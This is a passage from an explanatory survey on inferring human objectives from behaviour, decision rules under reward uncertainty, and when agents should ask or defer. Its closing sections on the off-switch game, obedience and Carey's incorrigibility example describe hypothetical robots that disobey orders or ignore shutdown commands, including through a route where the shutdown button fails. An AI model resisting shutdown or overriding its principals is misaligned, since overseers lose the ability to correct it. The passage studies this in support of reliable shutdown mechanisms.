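They then collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these flights and used it as the true human behaviour. They gave the agent a human model that mixed near-perfect play with the imitation, and the error in the inferred landing position fell as the share of imitation rose. This is encouraging, but the agent had only one number to infer, and the researchers improved its human model by mixing in the true behaviour itself. Developers who have to guess at improvements may not see the error fall so steadily.

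### The less hopeful results

Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they allow many more objectives. In a 2022 paper, they examine when an agent with unlimited data but a wrong model of the human will still learn a reward function whose best policies are the right ones. An agent that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate any error in that assumption, but one that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational can tolerate a great deal, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best action most often. A type-B user who deletes 27% of spare copies, or even 49%, meets this condition. The user who copies each file to an archive drive and then removes the original does not, if the agent's model leaves out the archive.

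Skalse and Abate find that if the agent must rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β. But the 2022 analysis treats two reward functions as either equivalent or different, so it can't distinguish a slight error in the inferred reward from a severe one.

The 2024 paper replaces this test with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank every policy in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that if the agent is wrong about the person's discount factor by any amount, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be within a distance smaller than 0.5 of the true one. They describe this distance as very large, because two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated. The same limit applies if the agent is slightly wrong about the transition probabilities the person has in mind.

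Potential shaping explains how a tiny error can matter so much. Suppose the agent assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the person really uses 0.98. Any reward function that fits the person's behaviour will still fit after the agent adds 0.99Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). But under the person's own discount factor, the added terms no longer cancel between steps, and each step into a state adds an extra 0.01 × Φ of that state. If a tidy folder has a Φ of 1,000, each step that ends with the folder tidy earns an extra 10 points, enough to outweigh the 1 point at stake in deleting a file.

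An agent would go this badly wrong only if it chose a reward function with huge offsetting terms. The agent in Hong and colleagues' grid worlds couldn't choose one, because the value of the goal was the only unknown. Hong and colleagues can therefore bound the harm from a wrong discount factor, while Skalse and Abate find no useful guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that developers protect the agent by restricting the reward functions it considers, but warn that the restricted set must still contain the true one.

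Another of their theorems shows that two users can rank policies in opposite orders however small the difference in their behaviour, provided behaviour changes continuously with the reward, as it does in the Boltzmann model. Suppose one user values deletion at 0.001 more than keeping and another values it at 0.001 less. With β = 1, they delete 50.025% and 49.975% of spare copies, but they rank policies in opposite orders. Mistaking one user for the other does little harm if the user really cares this little. It could do a lot of harm if the user cares strongly but acts erratically, since the agent can't tell a weak preference from a low β by behaviour alone.

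| Error in the agent's human model | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong β | No separate result | Ranking of policies still correct with unlimited data |
| Wrong discount factor | Error limited under log-concavity | No useful guarantee, however small the mistake |
| Wrong transition probabilities | Error limited under log-concavity | No useful guarantee, however small the mistake |
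| Any small difference in behaviour | Error limited under log-concavity, but potentially very large without it | No useful guarantee |

Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between values of θ. Two values can be close together yet rank policies in opposite orders, or far apart yet rank them identically. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also assume that only one θ fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that potential shaping creates. Their result is most useful for an agent with a few well-chosen unknowns, while Skalse and Abate's warning is more relevant to an agent that might infer almost any reward function from behaviour.

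### People who make systematic mistakes

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. A user may delete a file because they wrongly believe the folder has a recycle bin. An agent that assumes the user knows the facts will conclude that they don't mind losing the file permanently.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with several such biases, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. They used 20 small random decision problems, each with 64 possible objectives, and had an agent calculate its belief exactly. They scored the agent by *log loss*, which is high when the agent gives the true objective a low probability. An agent that assumed every person was noisily rational, with β = 10, often scored worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting belief.

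In one grid world, a person can walk to a small reward nearby or a larger one further away. A short-sighted person takes the small reward because they plan only a few steps ahead and never consider the larger one. The agent assumes that they compared the two, so it infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more to them. Seeing the person make the same choice again makes the agent more confident in this wrong conclusion.

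In many cases, the agent did much better than the noisy-rational agent even when it knew the type of bias but had the wrong strength. It also did better when it modelled short-sightedness in the wrong way, for instance as heavy discounting when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead. This suggests that developers should find out which biases matter in a task before they try to measure them precisely.

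Biases can even make people's objectives easier to infer. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave a driver one of four reward settings. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way under all four, so the agent learned almost nothing about which setting the driver had. Its log loss was 1.383, against 1.386 for assigning equal probability to all four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged when they cared less about speed but swerved off the road to overtake when they cared more, and the agent's log loss fell to 0.690. The agent needed an accurate model of the short-sighted driver to benefit. All the people in these experiments were simulated, and real people combine biases that researchers may not have identified.

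### Options the person did not have

An agent can learn from a choice only by comparing it with the alternatives. The denominator in the Boltzmann formula sums over every option the person had, and the agent has to guess what those were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

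The researchers tested this kind of error with simulated people who chose routes across grids containing lava. They varied whether the person had the best route available, and whether the robot's list left out routes the person had, included routes the person didn't have, or both. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the wrong list happened to help.

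| Did the person have the best route? | Error in the robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

If the person has the best route and takes it, extra routes on the robot's list do little harm, because the person would have rejected them. Freedman and colleagues prove that errors cancel on average if the person would choose the same thing from either list and the two lists are as likely to be swapped as not, because a swap turns every loss into an equal gain.

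The figure of 2.059 comes from a few cases with high regret, since the median was zero in every row and the worst case was 24.7. In one example, the person had only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list also included several shorter routes with less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted a long walk through lava, when they wanted the opposite.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that a person chose from a long list of options. Their test of a more realistic bias shows that this is safe only if the person noticed the best option on the list. A simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal, although staying away from it would have avoided the lava. The robot assumed the person had chosen from a longer list that included the better route, so it drew the wrong conclusion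 from the choice and had a regret of 0.666.

Language models may help to build more realistic lists of options. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses them to generate the alternatives that someone in a particular situation was probably choosing between. In earlier tests of inference from behaviour, researchers usually supplied the options in advance.

### Noticing that no objective fits

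An agent may also be unable to represent the person's objective. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away because they want it to keep its distance. The robot does not represent distance from people, but it tracks the height of its hand above the table. The push happens to lower the hand, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

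Bobu and colleagues address this by estimating β instead of holding it constant, and they call the estimate the robot's *situational confidence*. The estimate is high when some candidate objective explains the person's actions well, and low when the actions look random under every candidate. A low estimate makes the robot learn less from behaviour it can't explain. At β = 0, the Boltzmann model gives every action the same probability under every objective, so Bayes' rule leaves the robot's belief unchanged.

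When a person corrects a moving robot, it has no time for the full calculation. It compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push))

Here k is the number of dimensions in the push, effort is the squared size of the push, and λ is the weight the person is assumed to place on effort. Suppose there are seven dimensions, λ = 1 and the actual effort is 4. If the gentlest equivalent push has an effort of 3.5, the estimate is 7, and the person was probably trying to change a feature in the robot's model. If the gentlest equivalent push has an effort of 0.5, the estimate is 1, and most of the actual push was probably meant for something else. The robot uses examples from earlier volunteers to convert the estimate into a probability that the correction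 concerns a feature in its model, and it learns less from the correction when that probability is low.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own body, which was not one of its features, the robot had low confidence in every objective.

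They then repeated the request with the person in a different starting position. Some people's movements now kept the cup away from the laptop as well as from their body, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. Others took the shortest path that avoided their body, which brought the cup near the laptop, and the robot's confidence stayed low. So the method depended on the person happening to do something that the wrong objective couldn't explain.

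A robot can also mistake an awkward demonstration for a sign of an objective it doesn't know. The robot expected anyone who wanted the cup near the table to lower it immediately and keep it there, but most people lowered it gradually. One demonstration was often too ambiguous for the robot to identify the objective, although all twelve together were enough.

In a separate study, twelve people corrected the robot while it carried a cup. Two tasks involved a feature the robot knew about, and two involved one it did not. The researchers showed each person the movement to teach so they could measure the robot's regret. When the correction concerned an unknown feature, the robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret than one that kept β fixed (p = 0.001). When it concerned a known feature, their regret was about the same (p = 0.9991), so estimating β did not noticeably slow useful learning.

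Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot (p = 0.0046). They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This fits the method, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson without teaching it the right one. There were only twelve participants, and ten of them had a technical background.

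Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong objective may still fit well, and the shared folder shows how this can happen. Objective C spares linked copies, so if 30% of the copies have links, a user with this objective deletes the other 70%. An agent that considers only A and B, and counts only deletions, can't distinguish this user from a type-A user with β = 0.85. It will treat the files the user kept as slips and delete the linked copies. The estimate of β will fall to zero, and the agent will stop learning from this user, only if about half the copies have links.

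Adding features to the agent's model, such as one that lets it notice links, could solve this case. But Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer set of objectives also gives the agent more ways to explain behaviour wrongly. The agent needs more varied evidence before it can tell that none of the objectives is right.

### Inferring goals with language models

Language models can propose new goals in ordinary language, so the possible objectives don't have to come from a fixed list. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to suggest what a person might prefer and to estimate how likely each action would be under each preference. The method then uses these estimates to update its belief about the person's preferences. In the first study, it generated a range of plausible preferences and drew sensible conclusions from the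 observed actions. A later study gave several versions of the method the same list of preferences to compare them with an exact Bayesian calculation.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes another method, GOOD, which infers goals from conversation. For each candidate goal, a language model plays a user with that goal and estimates how likely that user would be to say what the real user said. GOOD uses these estimates to update the probability of each goal, and adds or removes goals as the conversation continues. In the folder example, it could in principle add objective C after the user mentions links.

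The language model's implicit model of how people talk and act now replaces the Boltzmann formula. Developers can't inspect it as easily as a single number such as β, and it may be wrong about particular users. The theorems on small errors also give little reassurance here, because the most favourable one assumes a fixed set of numerical parameters and behaviour that changes smoothly.

Language models sometimes recognise when evidence is weak. In one example from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model saw a single move in a block-stacking task, judged that the move could serve any of the candidate goals, and rated them all equally likely. In another, the model saw three moves that clearly began one of the target stacks, and it picked the right goal.

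How well a language model infers a person's goals also depends on the prompt. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models received a robot's incomplete list of goals and the plan a person expected the robot to follow, and had to infer the missing goals. A prompt that asked directly for all the person's true goals did far worse than another prompt. The models rarely asked the person a question unless the researchers told them to, even though a question could have revealed a goal that the plan left unclear.

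## Choosing an action before the objective is known

After watching a user, an agent may still be unsure what they want. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to the user wanting duplicate files deleted (objective A) and 10% to the user wanting every file kept (objective B). What it should do with the folder depends on how it weighs the likely benefit of deleting the duplicates against the small chance of losing files the user wanted.

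The table gives made-up rewards for three actions and scores each action by four decision rules. Bold marks the action each rule selects.

| Action | Reward under A | Reward under B | Expected reward | Worst reward | Largest regret | Average over worst 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the duplicates | 10 | −20 | **7** | −20 | 20 | −5 |
| Move them to a recoverable archive | 6 | −1 | 5.3 | −1 | **4** | **2.5** |
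| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 10 | 0 |

### Expected value

The expected-value rule multiplies each reward by the probability of its objective and adds the results. Deletion scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so the agent deletes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls maximising expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though it lists risk aversion and imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to it. If the probabilities are right and the agent makes many such choices, no other rule gives a higher average reward.

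The rule depends heavily on those probabilities. If p is the probability of A, deleting and archiving have equal expected value when 10p − 20(1 − p) = 6p − (1 − p), which gives p = 19/23, or about 83%. The agent archives if p is lower. The agent that was 73% sure of A after one deletion would archive, but the one that was 99.3% sure because it wrongly assumed β = 5 would delete.

Expected value also requires rewards on a common scale. Doubling a type-B user's rewards to −40, −2 and 0 doesn't change that user's preferences, but deletion now has an expected value of 5 and archiving 5.2, so the agent archives. Since developers can't infer the scale from behaviour alone, they have to assume one.

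### Worst-case reward

The worst-case rule, or *maximin*, ranks actions by their lowest reward under any objective on the list. It doesn't require probabilities, so it is useful when the agent has no good basis for assigning them. It also guarantees a minimum reward if the true objective is on the list.

The drawback is that even a very unlikely possibility can stop the agent from acting. It does nothing with the folder, and would still do nothing if the chance of B were one in a million. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

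The action that the worst-case rule selects also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains. Adding the same number to every action's reward under one objective doesn't change what the user prefers, but it can change which action has the best worst case. The table gives doing nothing a reward of 0 under both objectives, so another action can win only if it never scores below 0. If we measure rewards relative to deletion instead, deletion scores 0 under both objectives, the archive scores −4 under A and 19 under B, and doing nothing scores −10 under A and 20 under B. The rule then selects deletion, and it selects the archive if we measure relative to the archive.

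### Minimax regret

Minimax regret solves the problem of the zero by comparing each action's reward with the best one available under the same objective, which is 10 under A and 0 under B. Deleting could fall short of the best reward by at most 20, doing nothing by at most 10, and archiving by at most 4, so the agent archives.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, favour this rule because it penalises a policy under an objective only when another policy would have done better. It also guarantees that if a policy's largest regret is 4, no other policy can beat it by more than 4 under any objective on the list. Like the worst-case rule, this one needs no probabilities.

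However, the list of objectives can distort the choice. Suppose the developers add objective D, for a user whose disk is almost full, with rewards of 30 for deletion, 6 for the archive and 0 for doing nothing. The archive's largest regret rises to 24 while deletion's stays at 20, so the agent chooses deletion even if D is very unlikely.

Adding an action can have the same effect. If the agent could also run an aggressive cleaning program worth 27 under A and −100 under B, it would never do so, because the program's largest regret is 100. But the program raises the best reward under A to 27, so the archive's largest regret becomes 21 and the agent switches to deletion. This violates a condition that Gray states in *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*, that adding an option should not change the order of two others.

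### The average over the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average reward over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. In the folder example, the worst 20% of cases for either archiving or deleting are the 10% in which the user is type B and another 10% in which the user is type A. Over these cases, archiving averages (−1 + 6)/2 = 2.5 and deleting averages (−20 + 10)/2 = −5.

CVaR uses the agent's belief, so a very improbable objective has less influence than under the worst-case rule. But developers must choose the fraction, and their choice can change what the agent does. The agent does nothing if the fraction is below about 12%, archives between 12% and 57.5%, and deletes above that. Brown and colleagues give 10% or less as typical for risk-sensitive uses, and at that level the agent would leave the folder untouched.

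CVaR also fails when the agent's belief is overconfident. With the fraction at 20%, the agent deletes once its belief in A passes about 96.5%, so the agent that reached 99.3% after one deletion would delete under CVaR as well as under expected value.

### Finding a cautious policy for a long task

The folder example has only three actions to compare. A task with many steps has too many policies to list, so researchers need algorithms that search for a good one.

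One technique is to describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. Multiplying each frequency by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's total reward. Because this total is a weighted sum of the frequencies, an algorithm can use linear programming, a standard and efficient way to find the best solution under linear constraints.

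Regan and Boutilier use this technique to minimise regret. Their algorithm finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions, then looks for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret. It adds this function to the list and repeats until no function gives the policy more regret than those already listed. Planning one step at a time would not work, because the imagined opponent could then choose a different objective at every step.

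Searching for the worst reward function is slow, and the exact method is practical only for small problems. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10%. In tests on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions each, the researchers gradually revealed more about the true rewards. The minimax-regret policies lost much less true reward than the worst-case policies.

Brown and colleagues' method, BROIL, lets developers set a balance between average performance and caution. It looks for the policy that maximises

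λ × expected reward + (1 − λ) × CVaR

At λ = 1 this is the expected-value rule, and at λ = 0 it is pure CVaR. In the folder example, with CVaR covering the worst 20% of cases, the agent archives unless λ is above about 0.82.

The algorithm starts with a sample of reward functions drawn from the agent's belief. It calculates CVaR by trying different thresholds σ and keeping the highest value of

σ − (average shortfall below σ) / (fraction of cases)

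For the archive, the best threshold is 6. In 10% of cases the reward is 7 below it, so the average shortfall is 0.7 and the result is 6 − 0.7/0.2 = 2.5, as before. Linear programming can find the threshold and the policy together. Solving problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

In one experiment, BROIL decided when to replace parts in an ageing factory machine. Replacement was expensive, while neglect was usually cheap but occasionally very costly. The researchers drew 2,000 possible sets of costs and applied CVaR to the worst 1%. At λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. At λ = 0, it always replaced parts when the machine was oldest and sometimes in the two middle stages of wear. Intermediate settings gave up a little expected reward for a large improvement in the worst cases.

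A second experiment shows that an agent's caution depends on how it measures reward. The agent saw one demonstration on a grid, in which the demonstrator stayed on white cells and avoided red ones. It then had to choose a route from a corner where it had seen no demonstration. At λ = 0, a version that measured its own total reward took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the longer route crossed more of them. A version that measured its reward relative to the demonstrator's avoided red altogether. Brown and colleagues report that both versions did better than an earlier worst-case method and a risk-neutral one, but they warn that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

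BROIL needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements. The agent learns by trial and error, and the training algorithm scores every attempt under each candidate reward function. It then updates the policy, giving extra weight to the reward functions under which the current policy does badly.

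They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to collect trash and stay out of a grey border area. The robot's only evidence about the reward was people's preferences between three pairs of demonstrations. It collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the grey area. A robot that formed its belief in the same way but maximised expected reward collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there. Its averaged reward function gave about as much reward for staying in the white area as for collecting trash, so it had little incentive to collect trash. Hedging helped with both goals here, although the researchers reported results only for the best setting of λ (0.8).

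A purely cautious policy can also be hard to train. In a navigation task, crossing rough ground was worth 5 points on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. The policy trained at λ = 0 did worse on both expected reward and CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2, because training only on rare cases was unstable.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Developers often write down a reward function instead of letting the agent infer one from behaviour. The agent can still treat what they wrote as evidence about what they want. In *inverse reward design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that developers usually write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

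P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward the agent would earn in training by following the written reward)

Here β measures how good the developers are at writing rewards. If a behaviour would be equally good in training, relative to the alternatives, under two possible true rewards, the agent can't use the written reward to tell which of the two is correct.

Suppose developers give the agent 1 point for each duplicate it deletes and test it only on folders without linked copies. The tests give no evidence about the value of deleting a linked copy, so the agent should remain uncertain about it. If it then plans for the worst case, it leaves linked copies alone. This would protect the user with objective C, who wants those copies kept, as long as the agent can recognise a link.

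"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a simulated world called Lavaland. A designer writes a reward for a robot that will travel over dirt and grass to a target, and doesn't think of lava. The training map has no lava, but lava covers 5% of the test map. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive through it. The robot that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case mostly avoided the lava, even when it received only raw sensor readings and had no label for lava. Both robots did worse when the written reward relied on a program that sorted terrain into known types. The program sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The robot that used inverse reward design had to infer the reward from the program's classifications, which made it harder to identify what it should be uncertain about.

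The researchers also compared ways of planning for the worst case and found that choosing the worst reward function separately at each step worked better than choosing one for the whole route. Regan and Boutilier reject this approach for minimizing regret because it gives the imagined opponent too much power. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it helped because they had only a limited sample of reward functions. A single function in the sample might not assign every kind of terrain as low a reward as possible.

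This caution applies to anything unfamiliar, so the robot would avoid something valuable, such as a pot of gold, as readily as it avoids lava. The method also fails if none of the possible reward functions is a good approximation of the true one. The experiments used simulated designers whose errors followed a simple pattern.

### Planning with a belief about the person

In the experiments above, no person acts alongside the agent. When a person does, the agent can expect to learn more as it works. As in the assistance game, the person's objective is a hidden part of the state, which makes the task a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The agent's plan accounts for how later observations will change its belief.

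*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) addresses a circular problem. To plan, the robot has to predict what the person will do, but a cooperative person's behaviour depends on what the robot does. The researchers first compute how good each joint action would be if the person controlled the robot's actions as well as their own. For each possible objective, they use these values to model a person who usually makes good choices and sometimes makes worse ones. They then combine the models, so that the robot has to work out which objective the person has.

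In one test, a robot and a person had to repair two broken devices in the top-left and top-right corners of a 4×3 grid. Both had to be present for a repair, and the person had to fetch a component first. The person preferred to start with one of the devices, and the robot initially gave each a 50% chance of being the preferred one. One robot went to the left device and watched the person. If the person headed right, the robot crossed over to help repair the right device first.

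A setting called temperature controls how often the modelled person departs from the best actions. The table shows how often each robot completed the task with simulated people and with ten volunteers. The simulated people were themselves fairly erratic (temperature 0.5).

| Robot's assumption about the person | Success with simulated people | Success with volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an agreed joint plan | 0% | not tested |
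| Follows one fixed pattern for each objective | 3% | not tested |
| Takes only the best actions (temperature 0) | 14% | 16% |
| Sometimes departs from them (temperature 0.3) | 79% | 81% |
| Often departs from them (temperature 0.5) | 87% | 75% |

Volunteers often forgot to fetch a component. When they did, the robot that expected people to take only the best actions got stuck, while the other two usually recovered. The robot that did best with simulated people was not the best with volunteers, but the gap of six percentage points amounts to only about five of the 80 rounds each robot played. Preparing the robot with temperature 0.5 took almost two hours of computing for this tiny grid.

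The robot that You and colleagues call robust maximises expected reward across the modelled people and has no worst-case guarantee. It succeeded because its model of people included ordinary mistakes.

A neural network can replace this kind of planning. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) trains one with simulated people who share nine subtasks with an agent in a maze. The network receives 22 numbers: both players' positions, which subtasks are complete, and the probability that the person is heading for each one. From these, it estimates the long-term reward of each move. Each completed subtask adds 100 points to the reward, and each step subtracts 2.

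| Agent | Knows the person's intention | Infers it | Has no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' agent | 776.07 | 775.21 | 773.42 |
| Takes the most probable action | 768.98 | 768.54 | 763.38 |
| Acts on the most probable intention | 768.74 | 763.13 | 754.47 |
| Weights intentions by probability | 769.21 | 764.52 | 754.79 |

Lin and colleagues' agent had the highest score in every column, but when inferring intentions it beat the next-best agent by less than 1%. Inference raised its score by only 1.79 points compared with having no information, which is less than the penalty for one step. This maze is therefore a weak test of whether an agent benefits from knowing what a person wants. Inference helped an agent that acts on its single best guess more, raising its score by 8.66 points.

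### Why reversible actions help

Archiving did well in the folder example partly because archiving by mistake does little harm. It is even more valuable if the agent expects to learn the user's objective later, by watching the user or asking them.

Suppose the user soon makes their objective clear. If the agent has archived the duplicates, it can empty the archive for a type-A user, who gets the full 10 points, or restore the files for a type-B user, who loses 1 point. If the agent has waited, it can still delete the files for a type-A user, but that user gets only 8 points because they have had to put up with the clutter.

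| First action | Reward under A | Reward under B | Expected reward | Worst reward | Largest regret | Average over worst 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 | 20 | −5 |
| Archive, then decide | 10 | −1 | **8.9** | −1 | **1** | **4.5** |
| Wait, then decide | 8 | 0 | 7.2 | **0** | 2 | 4 |

Both reversible actions now beat immediate deletion under all four rules. The rules still rank archiving and waiting differently, but choosing the worse of the two does little harm.

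The benefit of archiving first shrinks if delay is harmful or the agent is overconfident. With a 90% belief in A, an expected-value agent should archive first as long as the delay loses a type-A user less than about 2.1 points. With a 99% belief, the limit falls to about 0.2 points, so an agent that is wrongly sure of A has little reason to archive first.

The agent also has to identify which actions it can fully undo. An archive that empties itself after 30 days protects only users who notice the missing file in time, and moving a linked copy can break a colleague's document until someone restores the copy. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, such as when the disk fills up and a program can no longer save its work.

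## Deciding when to ask or defer

An agent that is unsure what a user wants can ask before it acts. In the shared folder, if an agent thinks there is a 90% chance the user wants duplicates deleted (objective A) and a 10% chance they want every file kept (objective B), it expects 7 points from deleting. Whether it should ask first depends on how much the answer would improve its choice and how much trouble the question would cause.

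### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* from asking a question is how much more reward the agent expects if it chooses after hearing the answer than if it makes its best choice now.

Suppose the user answers truthfully. If the answer is A, the agent deletes the duplicates and earns 10. If it is B, the agent leaves the folder alone and earns 0. Before asking, the agent therefore expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is 2 more than it expects from deleting straight away. It should ask if the loss to the user in time and annoyance is less than 2 points.

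| Belief in A | Best action without asking | Expected reward | Expected reward with an answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Archive | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 73% | Archive | 4.1 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| 83% | Delete | 4.9 | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| 90% | Delete | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 99% | Delete | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

The answer is worth most when the agent's belief is about 83%, because deleting and archiving then look equally good. It is worth less at 50%, even though the agent is most uncertain about the objective there. An answer that could not change the agent's action would be worth nothing, even if it revealed a lot about the user.

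An overconfident agent stops asking too early. The agent that wrongly assumed β = 5 was 99.3% sure of A after seeing one deletion, when it should have been 73% sure. It values an answer at 0.14 points, but the answer is worth 3.2. If asking a question deducts 1 point, this agent deletes without asking, for an expected score of 1.9 points. Asking would have given an expected score of 6.3 after the deduction.

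Reversible actions reduce the need for questions. If the user will soon make their objective clear anyway, archiving first and deciding later has an expected reward of 8.9. Asking at the start raises that only to 9, so the gain may not justify even a trivial interruption.

### Letting the person veto an action

An agent can also announce what it plans to do and let the person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice for a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The person knows the action's value to them, U, but the robot has only a belief about U. Switching off is worth 0.

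A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is then the smaller of two numbers:

- the probability that U is positive × the average gain when it is;
- the probability that U is negative × the average loss when it is.

For deletion in the folder, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 10 = 9 points and the expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. Waiting is worth 2 points, the same as a truthful answer, because the veto gives the robot the same information. The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by waiting.

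The robot has a reason to defer only if the person's choice depends on U. If a random event such as lightning switched the robot off, the robot would learn nothing about the action from it and would have no reason to leave itself exposed.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the folder's user gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, whichever type they are. At a 90% belief in A, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 7.9, which is better than the 7 from acting alone. At a 99% belief, waiting is worth 8.9 and acting alone 9.7, so the agent should go ahead without permission. Waiting is better than acting alone only when the user's error rate is below about 18% at a 90% belief, or about 2% at a 99% belief.

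Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version of this trade-off for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × (average slope of the person's response) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrides the robot)

The slope measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person is good at telling good actions from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person's overrides were random. In one example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

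In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't fix the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less able to pick a good action to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### Obedience and wrong models

An agent doesn't have to treat an instruction as final. If the user with a 10% error rate says "keep everything", the agent's belief in A falls from 90% to 50%. Archiving is still better than doing nothing, so an agent that archives in this case expects 8.35 points overall, compared with 7.9 for one that always obeys. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves the general result in a model where each decision is independent of the last. A robot with a correct model of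 the person never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and it does better whenever the person is not perfectly rational.

The advantage can disappear when the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model lacks a feature the person cares about obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more. In the folder example, an agent whose model doesn't include linked copies would treat an order to keep one as a mistake. Milli and colleagues suggest using the person's first order to check the model. A robot that acts on whichever objective best explains the person's orders should follow almost any first order, so if it calculates that disobeying is better, its model is probably missing something and it should obey.

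*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a single programming error removes the robot's incentive to defer. One action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot score the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty robot then expects a positive reward from the action in either case, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. It causes the −50 outcome in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever orders they give.

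If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys, and earn 0.9 on average. This fails if the robot can take a route on which the shutdown button doesn't work. Carey argues for shutdown mechanisms that depend on one small, verified component rather than a correct model of everything the person values. A file system that refuses to delete anything without the user's confirmation would be a modest example.

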